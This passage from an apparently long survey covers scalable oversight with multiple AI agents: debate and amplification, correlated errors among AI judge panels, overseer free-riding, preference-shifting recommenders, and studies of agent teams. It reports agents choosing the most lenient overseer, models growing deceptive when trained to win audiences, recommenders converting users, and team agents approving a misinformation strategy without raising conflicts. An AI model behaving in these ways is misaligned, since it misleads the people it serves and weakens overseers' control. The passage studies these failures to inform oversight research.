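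The method has trouble with true arguments that are fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim has at most a chance $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance $\rho\epsilon$ of being wrong. A chain of ten steps that all have to hold has $\rho = 10$. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies favour it has $\rho = 4$, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. With $d$ levels of splitting, their main theorem guarantees that

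$$\text{honest prover's payoff} \ge \frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}, \qquad \text{any prover's payoff} \le \frac{\Pr[\text{correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

Only the left-hand guarantee requires a stable argument. If the only available argument for a true claim is unstable, the protocol rejects the claim, which makes the system less useful but not less safe.

For $\rho = 4$ and $d = 5$, the guarantee gives an honest prover only 1/4,096, so $\eta$ must be smaller than that for training to favour honesty. The bound on Bob's computation grows with $1/\eta^2$ and exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so the bound is practical only for short debates with few subclaims. An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects by changing the definition of stability.

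This protocol still needs the four conditions. The payoffs are zero-sum, and the theorem about training assumes that Bob gives his best response to Alice, which he wouldn't do if he were colluding with her. The last round requires a single source of human judgment, and the question has a fixed yes-or-no answer. An honest prover must also be able to answer every subclaim correctly, so debate can bring out what a model knows but can't correct what it gets wrong. The protocol uses the difference between weights and context by asking Alice for the relevant evidence in the last round without showing her the rest of the debate, so she can't tailor the evidence to her argument.

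### Copies that help one human

*Amplification*, which Paul Christiano and others proposed at about the same time as debate, uses copies of a model as assistants instead of rivals. A human splits a hard question into easier ones, the copies answer them, and the human combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, and copies of the improved model help with harder questions. Irving and colleagues argue that in theory amplification can solve the same class of problems as debate.

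In amplification, no copy gains by exposing another's mistake, so the method relies on the copies trying to help and on the human asking questions that would reveal an error. Irving and colleagues suggest training the question-asking system to expose inconsistencies, which would make amplification more like debate. Amplification also assumes a single human standard, since two people could combine the same answers into different conclusions.

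Mistakes can add up, too. If a question is split into ten parts, and each part is split the same way twice more, the copies answer 1,000 small questions. If each answer has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, all 1,000 are right only 37% of the time. If the errors always occurred together, all 1,000 would be right 99.9% of the time. Correlated errors can therefore help when every copy has to be right, although they do harm when copies check one another.

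### Adding debaters and judges

Irving and colleagues considered replacing the two debaters with a new pair at each step. An agent that speaks late then has no reason to defend a lie that an earlier agent told. But the judge has to score each statement separately, which is harder than picking an overall winner. Similarly, a novice can see who won a game of Go but not which moves were mistakes. Equilibria are also harder to compute with more than two players.

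Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGN*, compare a group of competing agents with a single agent that drafts as many answers as the whole group. Each agent in the group drafts some answers and submits one, and an AI evaluator ranks the submissions. They prove that some way of running the group gives the evaluator an answer at least as good as the single agent's, provided that the agents are comparable, their preferences don't run against the evaluator's, and none submits an answer when it has one that is better for both itself and the evaluator. Without comparable agents, one dominant and misaligned agent could leave the evaluator with almost worthless answers. Answers are also judged by the evaluator's preferences, so the result doesn't cover the evaluator's own mistakes.

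The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, shows that a majority vote on a factual question becomes more reliable as judges are added, provided each judge is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. If each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a panel of three and 92% in a panel of eleven. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a panel of three is right 35% of the time, which is worse than a single judge. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote as one remedy for judges who believe what they want to believe. It would remove individual biases but strengthen any that most of the judges share.

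When judges vote on a question of value, there may be no right answer to find. Suppose three friends are judging a debate about where to go on holiday together, and their preferences form a majority cycle: two of them prefer Alaska to Bali, two prefer Bali to Crete, and two prefer Crete to Alaska. Whatever Alice suggests, Bob can name a place that two of the three prefer, so whichever debater answers second wins. If both answer at once, the best strategy is to choose at random, as in Nash learning from human feedback. Either way, the result is not evidence of where the friends should go.

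Splitting a question into subclaims can also change the answer a group of judges gives. Suppose a town should build a clinic only if it is both needed and affordable. One judge thinks it is both, one thinks it is needed but not affordable, and one thinks it is affordable but not needed. A majority agrees with each subclaim, but two of the three judges oppose the clinic. A debate that puts the subclaims to a vote would therefore approve the clinic, while a vote on the whole question would reject it. More evidence may settle a disagreement about facts, but if the judges disagree about how much the town should be willing to spend, someone has to decide what they vote on and how to combine their votes.

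### Overseers who leave the work to others

Judges on a panel all look at the same case, but overseers often decide for themselves whether to look at all. Suppose any of $n$ overseers can check an agent's work at a cost $c$, and each loses $v$ if nobody does. An overseer working alone checks whenever $v$ is greater than $c$. With several, each may hope that somebody else will check. Economists call this the volunteer's dilemma. In the equilibrium where all the overseers behave alike, each checks with a probability $p$ that makes the cost equal to the expected benefit:

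$$c = v(1-p)^{n-1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Pr[\text{nobody checks}] = (1-p)^n = \left(\frac{c}{v}\right)^{n/(n-1)}$$

If the burden of checking is a tenth of the loss an overseer would suffer if nobody checked, a single overseer always checks. With two overseers, there is a 1% chance that nobody checks. That chance rises to 5.6% with five overseers and approaches 10% as the number grows. There are also equilibria in which one overseer always checks and the rest never do, so naming a responsible person solves the problem, but the group then gets only one check. AI overseers face the same choice if their training penalises them for using computing time.

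The principal usually can't see how carefully an overseer checked the work. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the economics of hidden effort to teams in which one AI agent supervises others. The supervisor doesn't see everything in the other agents' contexts or reasoning, and checking their work takes effort. A standard remedy from economics is to pay for results instead of a fixed wage. A principal could apply this to overseers by planting known faults and rewarding the overseers who find them.

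An agent with several overseers can look for the most lenient one. If three overseers approve a particular kind of harmful action 1%, 5% and 20% of the time, an agent that can choose among them can get approval 20% of the time by always asking the third.

| How the agent gets approval | Harmful actions approved |
|---|---|
| A random overseer decides | 8.7% |
| The agent chooses the most lenient overseer | 20% |
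| The agent asks each in turn until one agrees | 25% |
| All three must agree | 0.01% |

The last two rows assume that the overseers decide independently. An agent can end up in the second or third row without intending to deceive anyone, because training that rewards finished tasks would also reward asking whichever overseer says yes. Assigning overseers at random and making one overseer's refusal binding on all of them would prevent this selective asking.

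*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies how an agent and one human can learn to share the work of oversight. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust it or check. She can change the action only if the agent asks and she checks. Overman and Bayati prove that if the agent gains by acting more independently, the change can't harm the human, given an assumption about the burden of asking and a condition on the game's payoffs. The condition is that whenever only one player changes its behaviour, a single shared quantity changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. This always holds when everyone has the same payoff, but it may not hold when two overseers disagree about what counts as harm, and then the proof doesn't apply.

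### Copies as checkers

Suppose that five checkers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, all five miss the same fault only $0.2^5 = 0.032\%$ of the time. Suppose instead that half of the faults each checker misses are blind spots shared by all five. Then all five miss that 10% of faults, plus about 0.0015% from their remaining independent mistakes. That is about 300 times as many missed faults as in the independent case. Even a thousand checkers with the same blind spots would do hardly any better, which limits Drexler's case for safety in numbers.

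Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that two checkers make the same mistake:

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two checkers' error rates, and $\rho$ now stands for the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the checkers always fail together. In the example above, any two checkers both miss 11.1% of faults, instead of the 4% expected if their errors were independent, so $\rho$ is about 0.44.

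Two copies with the same prompt and no randomness make exactly the same mistakes, so the second adds nothing. Using different instructions, information or models can make their errors less correlated, but measurements suggest that a lot of correlation remains. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second comparison, which used a leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

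Other researchers have measured what shared errors do to panels of AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested models from seven families, mainly on how one sentence relates to another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used judges to check labels for online shopping data. All three convert the average correlation $\bar\rho$ between $n$ judges into an effective number of independent votes:

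$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
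| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

A panel's effective size can't exceed $1/\bar\rho$, however many judges it has, and for Kohli's judges that limit is about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same quality. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. But even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

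The effective number measures how independent a panel's votes are, not how accurate its verdicts are. In one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the more independent panel of eleven. On a safety dataset, the larger panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. Kohli's panel was either no better than its best member or clearly worse, whereas the *SynthAVE* panel beat all of its members. A panel can still be useful, but its agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent voters.

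Evidence is mixed on whether using models from different companies reduces the correlation between them. In *SynthAVE*, judges from the same family had a correlation of 0.53, against 0.34 for judges from different families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and in each of the three most similar pairs, the two models came from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims. With one way of reading the models' internal activations, pairing different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, that share rose slightly. The accuracy of the individual models mattered about as much as the correlation between them.

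A developer can catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models accept both claims, they must share at least one error. The test misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers look as consistent as correct ones. To find those cases, developers need test cases with known faults, and they should count how often all the checkers miss the same fault.

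### Judges that favour similar models

Shared errors also bias the scores AI judges give. If a judge and the model it grades make the same mistake, the judge marks the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks down right answers to questions it gets wrong itself.

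Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this bias with nine judges and 39 other models. They measured how similar each judge's mistakes were to each model's on 8,707 multiple-choice questions, then had the judges mark the models' free-text answers to the same questions. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% against 41%. Across all pairs, judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own. After they adjusted for accuracy, the correlation between score and similarity was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. They could not show that similarity causes the higher scores, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar without also changing its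 abilities.

The problem may grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. In 2026, Hossain and colleagues tested three leading models and found that they made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Better models make fewer mistakes, so the total number of shared errors can still fall, but another leading model becomes less likely to notice the ones that remain.

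### Scaling laws for one overseer

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels models how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap in ability between an overseer and the system it oversees. Engels rates both on the Elo scale from chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9%. Skill at overseeing rises with general ability, except where a model is too weak to oversee at all or already oversees as well as it can. Engels also studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Across a gap of 400 points, oversight succeeded an estimated 52% of the time in debate and 9% to 14% of the time in three other games, which involved social deception, hidden flaws in code and a simulated conflict.

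At each level, the model has one overseer and one system. It therefore doesn't show how much a second overseer would add, which depends on how often both make the same mistakes and whether each relies on the other to do the checking. It also leaves out systems that help one another evade an overseer, and principals who disagree about what counts as success. An overseer that judges agents one at a time can also miss harm that results from the combined actions of several agents.

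## What changes when the environment adapts

An agent's surroundings change as other agents learn, people change their minds, a model's own output alters its training data, and rivals look for weaknesses. An overseer's correct judgment of an agent can therefore become wrong within months. Each kind of change undermines different guarantees. Carichon and colleagues criticize alignment research for often treating alignment as something developers achieve once and then maintain.

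### Other agents that learn

When several agents share a world, what happens next depends on all their actions. One agent, $i$, faces an average over what the others do:

$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions and $\pi_{-i}$ for their policies. The rule $T$ on the right never changes, but $T_i$ can change whenever another agent updates its policy.

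Suppose two delivery firms each use an AI agent to send a van over a bridge or through a tunnel. A van on the bridge has a 90% chance of arriving on time if it is alone there, but only 30% if both vans take the bridge. In the tunnel, the chance is 60% whatever the other van does. If agent 2 takes the bridge one day in five, agent 1 does best to take it too, because its chance of being on time is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 78\%$. If agent 2 learns to take the bridge four days in five, that chance falls to 42% and the tunnel becomes the better choice. Agent 1's results get worse even though its policy and the roads haven't changed.

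The usual proofs that a method such as Q-learning finds the best policy require a fixed transition rule. They still apply if the other agents follow fixed policies, even random ones, as *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) points out. Once the others learn, the best policy depends on their current policies. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where each player learns to beat the other's favourite move and both can keep changing strategies forever. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), agents that ignore one another's learning may never settle on stable policies, though they often do well enough in practice.

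| Situation | What survives |
|---|---|
| The other agents don't learn | The single-agent guarantees |
| Two agents with opposite payoffs | An agent can learn a strategy that is safe against any opponent |
| All agents share one payoff | Agents can learn the best joint policy, but only under strong assumptions about one another |
| Potential games | Agents that learn separately can reach a Nash equilibrium, though not always a good one |
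| Other games | No general guarantee |

*A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) summarises the results behind the second and third rows. In a *potential game*, one shared quantity tracks what each agent gains by changing its own behaviour, which is the condition in Overman and Bayati's proof about oversight. The delivery example is a potential game, as is any game with a shared payoff. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proves that agents using a particular gradual learning method reach an equilibrium in such games if they learn in small enough steps. Sun, Liu and colleagues show in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (2023) that the number of steps grows with the required accuracy at the same rate as for a single agent, if each agent can evaluate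 its policy exactly.

Without the small steps, the agents might never settle. If both vans start on the bridge and each agent switches overnight to the route that would have been best that day, both take the tunnel the next day, return to the bridge the day after, and keep alternating.

### People whose preferences change

The main theorem about assistance games needs the human's preferences, $\theta$, to stay fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let them change, and let the AI system affect how. The transition rule becomes

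$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ covers anything that affects how the person judges an outcome at step $t$, including beliefs and moods. The same event can now have different values under different $\theta$.

This makes "satisfy the person's preferences" ambiguous. In one of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant can't obey both the earlier and the later Alice. Recording $\theta$ as part of the state would let the assistant predict her change of mind, but it would still need a rule for which Alice to obey.

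In another example, a recommender system can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now values being shown a conspiracy theory at −100, but if he comes to believe them, he will value each one at +100. A system that adds up his reactions as they occur gets −100 for the first theory and +100 for each later one, so over three or more steps it scores highest by converting him. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose instead.

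| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early views |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Can't aim to improve on that path, and may still influence them |
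| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how they change | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | Can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every version, none of which may end up worse off than without the system | Often permits only inaction |

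Carroll and colleagues compare recommender systems trained on clicks to the first objective. Standard RLHF for chatbots is close to the second, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Training a reward model once and then optimising it resembles the third. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer collects his preferences, such a system would work to keep him one.

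Ignoring future preferences doesn't remove the incentive to influence them. For example, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that serves his initial wish pushes him to become one, and he then stops wanting to be a poet.

These are toy examples, and they assume that the designer knows exactly how people's preferences change. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because the choice remains hard even with perfect knowledge. Several of the objectives also depend on a baseline of what would have happened without the system. If a rival's recommender would have converted Bob anyway, the baseline includes the rival's influence, and a system that left him alone would do little to protect his original views.

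### Data that the model changes

A bank that predicts a borrower will default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions *performative*. They call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that appear once people use it. For a model with parameters $\phi^*$, this means

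$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\phi^*)}\left[\ell(z;\phi)\right]$$

where $D(\phi^*)$ is the distribution of data that results from using $\phi^*$ and $\ell$ measures the error on an example $z$. Retraining a stable model on fresh data returns the same model.

In RLHF, $\phi$ can stand for the reward model. The developer fits it to comparisons of an earlier policy's answers, so it may be wrong about the different answers that the newly trained policy gives. A stable reward model would be the best fit to comparisons of answers from the policy it trains, but it could still be badly wrong about answers that this policy never gives.

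Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon\kappa < 1$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when the model changes by a given amount, and $\kappa$ depends on the shape of the error function, which must curve upwards everywhere. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\kappa$, so if $\varepsilon\kappa$ is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance at least a thousandfold. Neural networks' error functions don't curve upwards everywhere. Policy training can also make $\varepsilon$ large, since a small gap in reward can cause a large change in how often the model gives an answer.

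If the condition fails, retraining may cycle without settling. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½ and 1 whenever it is lower, so each new model predicts the opposite of the last. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad class of learning algorithms reaches stability however the model affects the data, and *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to reinforcement learning. The stable result is a mixture of models rather than a single one. In the example, alternating between predictions of 0.49 and 0.51 is close to stable, because the outcomes then average 0.5.

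A stable model also need not have the lowest error. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose bias grows with the prediction. The model with the lowest error exaggerates the bias, because a more biased coin is easier to predict. A system optimised for its eventual accuracy therefore has an incentive to make people more predictable, much as the recommender had an incentive to convert Bob.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how much retraining helps a reward model. A large, fixed model replaced human judges. In each of four rounds, it compared the newest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers used the comparisons to train a new, much smaller reward model and then a new policy. After one round, the judge scored a policy that had moved far from its starting point below zero. After four rounds, policies that had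 moved as far still scored above zero, but most gains had tapered off after the third round, and the policies still exploited the reward model to some extent. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best, as did restarting the policy from the original model each time.

The simulated judge's preferences never changed, so this is evidence that retraining can handle new answers, but not that it can handle people influenced by those answers. Repeatedly collecting new comparisons is also often impractical for human annotators, according to *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025).

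### Rivals that respond

A changing dataset has no interest in making a model fail, but a rival may. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, studies cases in which an agent that could have done well damages its own results because of what other agents do. He lists five kinds:

- *Accidental steering.* Several agents together push a system past a limit that none would have reached alone. Suppose a fishery collapses if the total catch exceeds 10 tonnes, and four fleets take 2 tonnes each. Any two fleets can safely take another tonne, but if three do, the fishery collapses.
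- *Coordination failure.* Agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, like research groups that spend so much effort competing for grants that the research suffers.
- *Adversarial optimisation.* One agent exploits its knowledge of what another is optimising. Owners of power plants can schedule maintenance to move the prices that an automated electricity market calculates, as Enron did legally.
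- *Input spoofing and filtering.* An opponent feeds an agent false evidence, such as fake reviews, or hides true evidence from it.
- *Goal co-option.* An opponent tampers directly with the agent's reward, training labels or output.

Retraining can make the fourth kind worse. If a chatbot learns from users' ratings every week, a competitor can submit false ratings every week. Manheim suggests limiting how hard agents optimise, for instance by having them choose at random among their better options. That helps against accidental steering but doesn't stop an opponent who is looking for weaknesses.

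Manheim argues that such failures are unavoidable because no agent can fully model the others. That seems right, but it doesn't show how serious the failures will be. Many of his examples involve people or very simple programs, such as two pricing bots on Amazon that raised the price of a biology book to tens of millions of dollars.

### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training language models to compete for an audience makes them less honest. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: selling electronics from Amazon listings, writing campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and writing social media posts about news articles. The instructions told the models to stay faithful to the source. Training went as follows:

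1. The model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or article.
2. GPT-4o mini played 20 characters, who commented on the messages and chose one. The characters included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.
3. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model learned to imitate the message most characters preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. In *text feedback*, it also learned to predict the characters' comments.

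El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its original version on 1,024 new items, while GPT-4o checked the messages for misconduct. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task and model | Win rate against the original | Misconduct | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
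| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | | Populism | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| | | Populism | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.0% | 1.4% |

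Misconduct rose in nine of the ten comparisons. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, though the listing didn't mention silicone, and another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was by combining some results from different runs. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise comes from Llama with text feedback. The election figures also combine different runs. The social media figures come from one run, in which engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. All the rises are relative to starting rates, which were low except for populism. For example, Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 in 1,024 to about 13.

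The checks were also crude. The disinformation check flagged any number or quantitative claim missing from the source, even if it was true, and the populism check flagged phrases such as "fight for the people".

Results from simulated audiences support part of the claim. El and Zou showed pairs of sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the simulated result. The choices came from 38 people judging 49 products, so they were not fully independent and are somewhat weaker evidence than 925 independent choices would be. The gain in persuasiveness carried over to people for one model and one task, but training on real customers might not produce the same dishonesty, because customers can check facts, return products and avoid a seller who misled them.

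The results also depended on how El and Zou described the characters. When they replaced the biographies with age, sex, education, income and place of residence, misrepresentation still rose by 18% on average and populism by 19%. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

It is also unclear how much competition contributed to the result. Both messages in training came from the same model, and no rival adapted. A monopolist that trained its model to please customers might get the same result. To isolate the effect of competition, researchers would have to compare the same models with and without rivals. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) does this with 12 leading models in long-running simulated commerce.

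Other work from 2026 extends the experiment by letting agents adapt to competition, which brings the set-up closer to Critch's worry about alignment wearing away. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bid for contracts and rewrite their own instructions between rounds. They drifted towards deception without being prompted to deceive. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) reports that agents won more contracts by misrepresenting what they could do. But the agents compete in a text simulation, which may not capture the long-term damage from a bad reputation.

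### When retraining keeps up

Developers can keep a model up to date by repeatedly collecting feedback and retraining when the world changes slowly and the model doesn't influence the feedback. If people's tastes shift by one point a month for reasons unrelated to the model, a model retrained monthly is never off by much more than a point, while one retrained yearly may be off by twelve.

Retraining can also work when the model does influence the feedback, as long as part of the feedback is independent of it. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives the example of a video site that promotes the videos it expects people to watch longest. Suppose a video's average viewing time is $s + bf$, where $s$ reflects its quality, $f$ is the site's current prediction and $b$ is the strength of the site's influence. If training also penalises large predictions with strength $\delta$,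 the next prediction is

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{s + b f_t}{1+\delta}$$

Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the final prediction by $b/(1+\delta)$. Without the penalty, the predictions settle only if $b$ is between −1 and 1, but a large enough penalty makes them settle however strong the influence is. If $b$ is the same for every video, the final predictions rank the videos by quality.

However, videos may differ in how they respond to promotion. Suppose quality alone would earn a documentary 10 minutes of viewing and a clickbait video 6, with $b = 0.2$ for the documentary and $b = 0.7$ for the clickbait. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 12.5 and 20 minutes, so the site promotes the clickbait. With $\delta = 1$, they settle at 5.6 and 4.6, which are too low but in the right order. Retraining converges in both cases, so a developer can't conclude from convergence that the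 model has learned what people value.

Bob is a harder case because once he believes the conspiracy theories, he sincerely gives feedback in favor of seeing more of them. Carroll and colleagues warn that periodic retraining may just confirm his new preferences. A developer could consult people who haven't used the system, or check factual claims against outside sources, but neither would settle whether the system should serve Bob's original preferences or his new ones.

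Hardt also shows that a developer can measure the system's influence from two consecutive rounds of retraining, because each change in the predictions is $b/(1+\delta)$ times the one before. This requires $s$ and $b$ to stay constant. If a rival site retrains its own system in the meantime and draws viewers away, the developer can't tell from those rounds alone how much of the change its own system caused.

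## Whether models that behave well alone behave well in teams

Theory shows that a group of faithful agents can fail. To test whether language models do, researchers in 2026 gave the same work to a single agent and to a team running on the same model. The teams usually behaved worse, though how much worse depended on the model, the task and the team's structure. Anthropic employees or research fellows worked on all four main studies, and most of the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models.

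### One job for one agent or for a team

Shen and colleagues used 12 tasks in which making money conflicted with behaving well. Ten involved writing a consulting proposal. They based each of these on a large enforcement action by a US federal agency, so a profitable but harmful answer was always available. The other two involved writing programs, one to recommend news articles and one to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI grader scored the proposals for business value and for "ethics", defined here as following the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude. The researchers scored the programs by running them on new data. All scores run from 0 to 1.

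In one task reported by Shen and colleagues, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. A single agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 recognised that targeting the most profitable customers would be predatory lending, and proposed programmes to improve customers' financial health instead. It scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. A team of agents running on the same model proposed finding customers in low-income areas and selling them 18-month loans with automatic offers to refinance. The team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

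Refusals explain about 22% of the gap in ethics scores between single agents and teams. Refusing a task earns a perfect score, and single agents refused more often. On the grader's original scale of 1 to 7, single agents led by 2.92 points overall and by 2.27 when Shen and colleagues left the refusals out. Human raters also judged 74 of the proposals by what would happen if someone carried them out. They gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, a somewhat smaller gap than the AI grader's 0.85 and 0.42.

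Some agents in the consulting teams objected, but their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to them, so the objections never reached the final proposal. In one software run, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict.

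The table shows how far the team's ethics score fell below the single agent's. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, closed most of this gap on some tasks but not on others.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

On the news task, Opus 4.5 made single agents and teams more cautious by the same amount, which left the gap as it was.

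Shen and colleagues found no clear gap between working alone and working in teams for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, but this is weak evidence that alignment carries over to teams of those models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, so a team could not score much lower. GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, so its teams barely functioned.

### Whether better models close the gap

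*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) followed up on these results with five Claude models. In the basic software team, a project manager split the job into eight parts and gave each to a different coder, and the coders couldn't message one another. The researchers ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times.

Their sepsis task forces a choice. Treating a patient costs \$4,000, sending one home costs \$500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions ask for a program that catches at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most \$1,000 per patient. In the test data, 28 of 100 patients have sepsis, so the program must treat at least 27 people, which costs at least

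$$\frac{27 \times 4{,}000 + 73 \times 500}{100} = 1{,}445$$

dollars per patient. Staying within the budget means treating at most 14 people, so half of the patients with sepsis would die even if the program never treated anyone by mistake.

No program can meet both goals, so Srinivasan and colleagues used a single agent's choice as the standard, reasoning that it reflects a fully informed decision. A gap therefore means that a team chose differently from the same model working alone, not that the team broke a clear rule. The table shows the gaps in percentage points.

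| Model | Share of sepsis cases caught | Share of recommended articles that were not misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | between −12 and −17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | between −12 and −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | between −12 and −17 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | between −12 and −17 |
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. Opus 4.5 had almost closed the sepsis gap in Shen and colleagues' test, but the next two Opus models had large gaps in this study. The two studies organised their teams differently, which may explain some of the difference. A developer can't assume that a good result for one model, task or team will hold for another.

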